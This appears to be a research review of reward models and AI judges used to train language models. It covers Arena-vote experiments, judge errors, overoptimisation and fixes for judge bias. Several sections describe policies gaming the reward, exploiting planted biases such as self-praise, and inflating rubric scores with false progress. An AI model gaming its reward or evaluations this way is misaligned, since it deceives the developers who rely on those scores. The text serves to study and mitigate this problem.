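Frick and colleagues measured the outcome with human votes instead of tests. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each selected answers, and DPO training on each model's selections produced nine policies. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes comparing these policies and three models without this training.

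For each reward model, the table shows how often it agreed with people on hard prompts in a separate set of votes, and the Arena score of the policy trained with it. The starting model scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

| Reward model | Agreement with people | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
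| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. These four include Nemotron, by far the largest of the nine, and both Skywork models, which scored 73.1% and 75.8% on RewardBench 2. The largest gain was a modest 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes.

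Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on individual pairs of answers best predicted the Arena scores. A reward model's ability to rank chatbots correctly barely predicted them, even though leaderboards need that ability. A judge that ranks models well may therefore work poorly as a reward model, and vice versa.

A reward model's performance on the types of prompt it handled worst also predicted the outcome better than its average performance. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model mainly on those prompts. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is another reason to report a fix's results by domain.

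All of these correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. With nine points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. Frick and colleagues also found the 0.80 correlation by comparing many measures. The correlation in the table above is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models.

Voters may also reward style. Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for features such as length and formatting. Agreement with people then predicted the scores slightly less well, while accuracy on questions with a checkable answer predicted them as well as before.

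DPO is also an easier test of a reward model than PPO. Each reward model selected from a fixed set of answers that the starting model had already written. In PPO, the policy would have generated new answers during training and been updated to produce more like those that scored well.

Other experiments mostly found a weaker link between benchmark scores and training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges match an individual user's taste, reports rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks and 0.37 for the new one. *R-Align* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy predicted training results poorly, but that a score which also checks the judge's reasons predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one dataset. Checking the reasons would catch a judge that picks the right answer because it is longer, which an accuracy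 test would miss.

### Errors that slow training, do nothing or help

One reason for the weak correlations is that accuracy treats all errors alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter. In the simplest version of their theory, the training pressure on an answer is

pressure = p × (score − average score)

where p is the policy's current probability of writing the answer and the average covers everything the policy writes. Positive pressure makes the answer more likely.

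Some judge errors therefore have almost no effect on the trained model. If the policy hardly ever writes an answer, p is close to zero and the answer's score barely matters. If an answer scores below the average, training makes it less likely, so when the average is 6, it makes little difference whether the judge gave a bad answer 2 or 4.

The familiar error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which teaches the policy to write bad answers. A smaller error can also do harm. If the judge gives a common bad answer a middling score that is still above the policy's average, the policy may keep producing that answer for a long time before it moves on to better ones.

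Surprisingly, some judge errors help training. Suppose the best answer should score 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average score is then −0.62. The table shows the pressure on both answers when the judge is right and when it wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

| Answer | Correct scores | Mediocre answer scored −1 |
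|---|---|---|
| Best (1% of answers) | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre (20%) | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 | 0.20 × −0.02 = −0.004 |

With correct scores, training reinforces the mediocre answer about 17 times as strongly as the best one, because the policy writes it more often. The policy soon writes little else, which brings the average score close to 0.8. Progress then almost stops, because the best answer is very rare and scores only slightly above average. With the wrong score, the policy learns the best answer without this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

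The proof assumes a much simpler model than a real chatbot, with a single prompt and exact updates. The effect also depends on how similar the two answers are, because learning a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may not interfere with learning the best one. But a similar effect occurred when Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When they gave half a point for each constraint and one was much easier than the other, the model could end up learning only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. Rubrics usually give partial credit, so they could cause the same problem.

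Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust accuracy. A judge normally gets a point if it scores the good answer above all the bad ones. Under harm-aware accuracy, it also gets the point if it scores every bad answer below the average score of the policy's own answers to that prompt.

For example, suppose the policy's own answers score 6 on average. A judge that scores the good answer 3 and the bad one 4 gets the point, because training would push both down, but a judge that scores them 7 and 8 doesn't. A second version also gives more weight to answers that the policy is likely to write. Both versions depend on the policy, so a judge has no single harm-aware score that a leaderboard could publish.

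They tested the measure by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help.

The weakness may be partly that the measure counts too many errors as harmless. In the example with scores of 3 and 4, the good answer might be the best one available, and training would make the model less likely to produce it. Harm-aware accuracy can't detect this because the labels show only which answer is better, not how good it is.

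### A less accurate judge can train a better policy

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a practical case in which less accurate judgments were usually more useful for training. Their judges marked medical and scientific answers against a rubric, either by deciding whether each criterion was met or by rating it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, but the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

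The likely reason is that ratings separated answers that yes-or-no verdicts had scored the same. This left fewer groups entirely tied, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer ties.

The gains were small, from 0.5 to 3.2 points out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the judge's family, graded the policies and helped set the gold labels. With a weaker judge, ratings gave better policies in only three of eight comparisons. Accuracy and usefulness sometimes fell together. When the judge marked all the criteria in one call instead of separately, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings and the policies were usually slightly worse.

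A judge can also fail to distinguish between the answers it has to score in training. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, that gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples from the policy being trained, so its scores provided little information about which attempts were better. To check for this before training, a developer can sample several answers from the actual policy for each of a few hundred prompts, score them using the judge with the bias fix applied, and count the prompts for which every answer gets the same score.

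### Training looks for overrated answers

A benchmark samples ordinary answers, but training pushes the model toward the answers that the judge scores highest. If the judge overrates a rare feature, that feature will appear far more often in training than in a benchmark.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers have such a feature. The chance that at least one of N answers has it is 1 − 0.99^N:

- One answer: 1%
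- 16 answers: 15%
- 100 answers: 63%

If the judge always scores the feature highest, best-of-16 will return an answer with it 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a larger effect because each update makes the feature more common in the next round. It can also find much rarer features. A run that sampled 16 answers to each of 100 prompts for 600 steps would produce 960,000 answers, so a feature found in one answer in 100,000 would appear about ten times. A benchmark with 350 pairs would probably not contain it.

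Choosing from more answers can still improve results. When Zhang and colleagues used a judge to choose among answers from an unchanged policy, the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 points with 40. Because the policy stayed the same, there was no second round in which a feature the judge overrated could spread.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account of the problem in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human graders, they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained a policy on a smaller model's scores, those scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

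The same thing happens with newer judges that apply rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* reports a run in which GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for training a medical model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

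Training with a more accurate judge helps a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a weak judge and a strong one, then checked the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) agreed with these three models on 82.9% of medical criteria, compared with 92.1% for the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B).

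Mahmoud and colleagues then measured what share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check were rejected by all three checking models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training, so most of the policy's apparent progress by the end was false. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A developer could have identified the better judge from the benchmark figures, but could not have predicted from the 82.9% figure that the share of false progress would grow. The researchers ran each set-up only once.

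They also found a problem with the rubrics that fixing the judge's bias cannot solve. When the checking models used the rubric, they preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults, so even a judge that applied the rubrics perfectly would have encouraged such answers.

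### Equal biases with different results

Even an exact measurement of a bias may not predict whether a policy will exploit it. Wang and colleagues planted four biases in a judge, one at a time, and trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task. The judge added the same half-point bonus for certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. A benchmark that measured the bonus would have rated all four as equally serious.

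The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It never did so in the other two, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour was too rare in that kind of task.

Biases took hold sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and its exploitation did not begin until step 478. Training reinforces whatever accompanies success, so such a feature spreads even before the policy benefits much from the bias. The pattern is based on only six runs, but a developer can easily compare how often a surface cue appears in the policy's good and bad answers before training.

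Because exploitation can start late, a short trial run may miss it. Developers need to watch the policy throughout training, but grading it repeatedly with stronger models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a check that needs no other model. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. If this gap stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In their four runs, the gap tracked the stronger models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. When the training judge was weak, its score never gave a clear signal to stop.

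### Correcting the judge as the policy changes

The most direct remedy is to collect new answers from the policy during training, have people label them, and retrain the reward model. This is slow and expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a cheaper correction that reuses the old labelled pairs. They retrain the reward model partway through, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

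weight = (p₁ × p₂) / (q₁ × q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the current policy's probabilities of writing the two answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the starting model's. If the policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets six times the weight. These ratios can become enormous for long answers, so Ackermann and colleagues shrink them heavily.

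The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The corrected runs retrained the reward model twice.

| Task and policy | PPO | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Reweighting may not be the main reason for these gains. After each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also measured drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single test run on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two.

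The method also can't supply information that the old pairs lack. If none of them contains the feature that the policy has started to exploit, no choice of weights will teach the reward model to ignore it.

Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses the policy's new answers but labels them automatically. In their implementation, the earlier method did worse than plain PPO on both summary tasks, with win rates of 57.1% and 72.8%. This suggests that new answers help little if their labels are poor.

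### Has anyone trained on a fixed judge and asked people about the result?

The most convincing test of a bias fix would be to train two policies from the same starting model, one with the original judge and one with the fixed judge, then have independent raters compare them without knowing which was which. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with human raters for a fix aimed at a known bias, though a few come close.

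*Rubric Dropout* tests a change to the reward and uses a separate model as the rater. At each training step, the method drops a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria so that the policy can't rely on the same shortcut every time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives the average score Claude assigned to the 8-billion-parameter policies late in training.

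| Test | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science questions | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

The method reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The method doesn't target any particular bias, so these results can't show what removing a preference for length or citations would achieve.

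Wang and colleagues also trained a policy without any planted bias, which indicates how much a perfect fix might help. That policy scored 47.4 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, up from 42.8 before training. The policies that learned to exploit a planted bias scored between 36.1 and 44.4, so removing the bias entirely would have gained 3 to 11 points. The planted biases were artificial and carried a large bonus, and a real fix would probably leave some of the bias in place.

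Other studies lack either an independent rater or a comparison with the unfixed judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one gold-standard judge both labeled the judges' training data and evaluated the policies, so a bias in that judge would go unnoticed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used human raters, who preferred the trained policy to its starting model in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. But the raters were few and not experts, and the study did not compare the policy with one trained on a different version of the reward.

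The closest case with many human votes is Frick and colleagues' experiment, which included OffsetBias among its nine reward models. Park and colleagues had trained OffsetBias on extra data to resist common biases. It agreed with people on only 59.1% of hard prompts, slightly less than a trivial model that scores answers by length (59.8%). Yet the policy trained with it scored 1200 in human votes, the fourth best of the nine and 22 points above the starting model. The fix may even have lowered OffsetBias's agreement with the voters, if they favoured long answers. Frick and colleagues didn't train a policy on the same reward model without the extra data, so we can't tell how much of the 22 points came from the fix.
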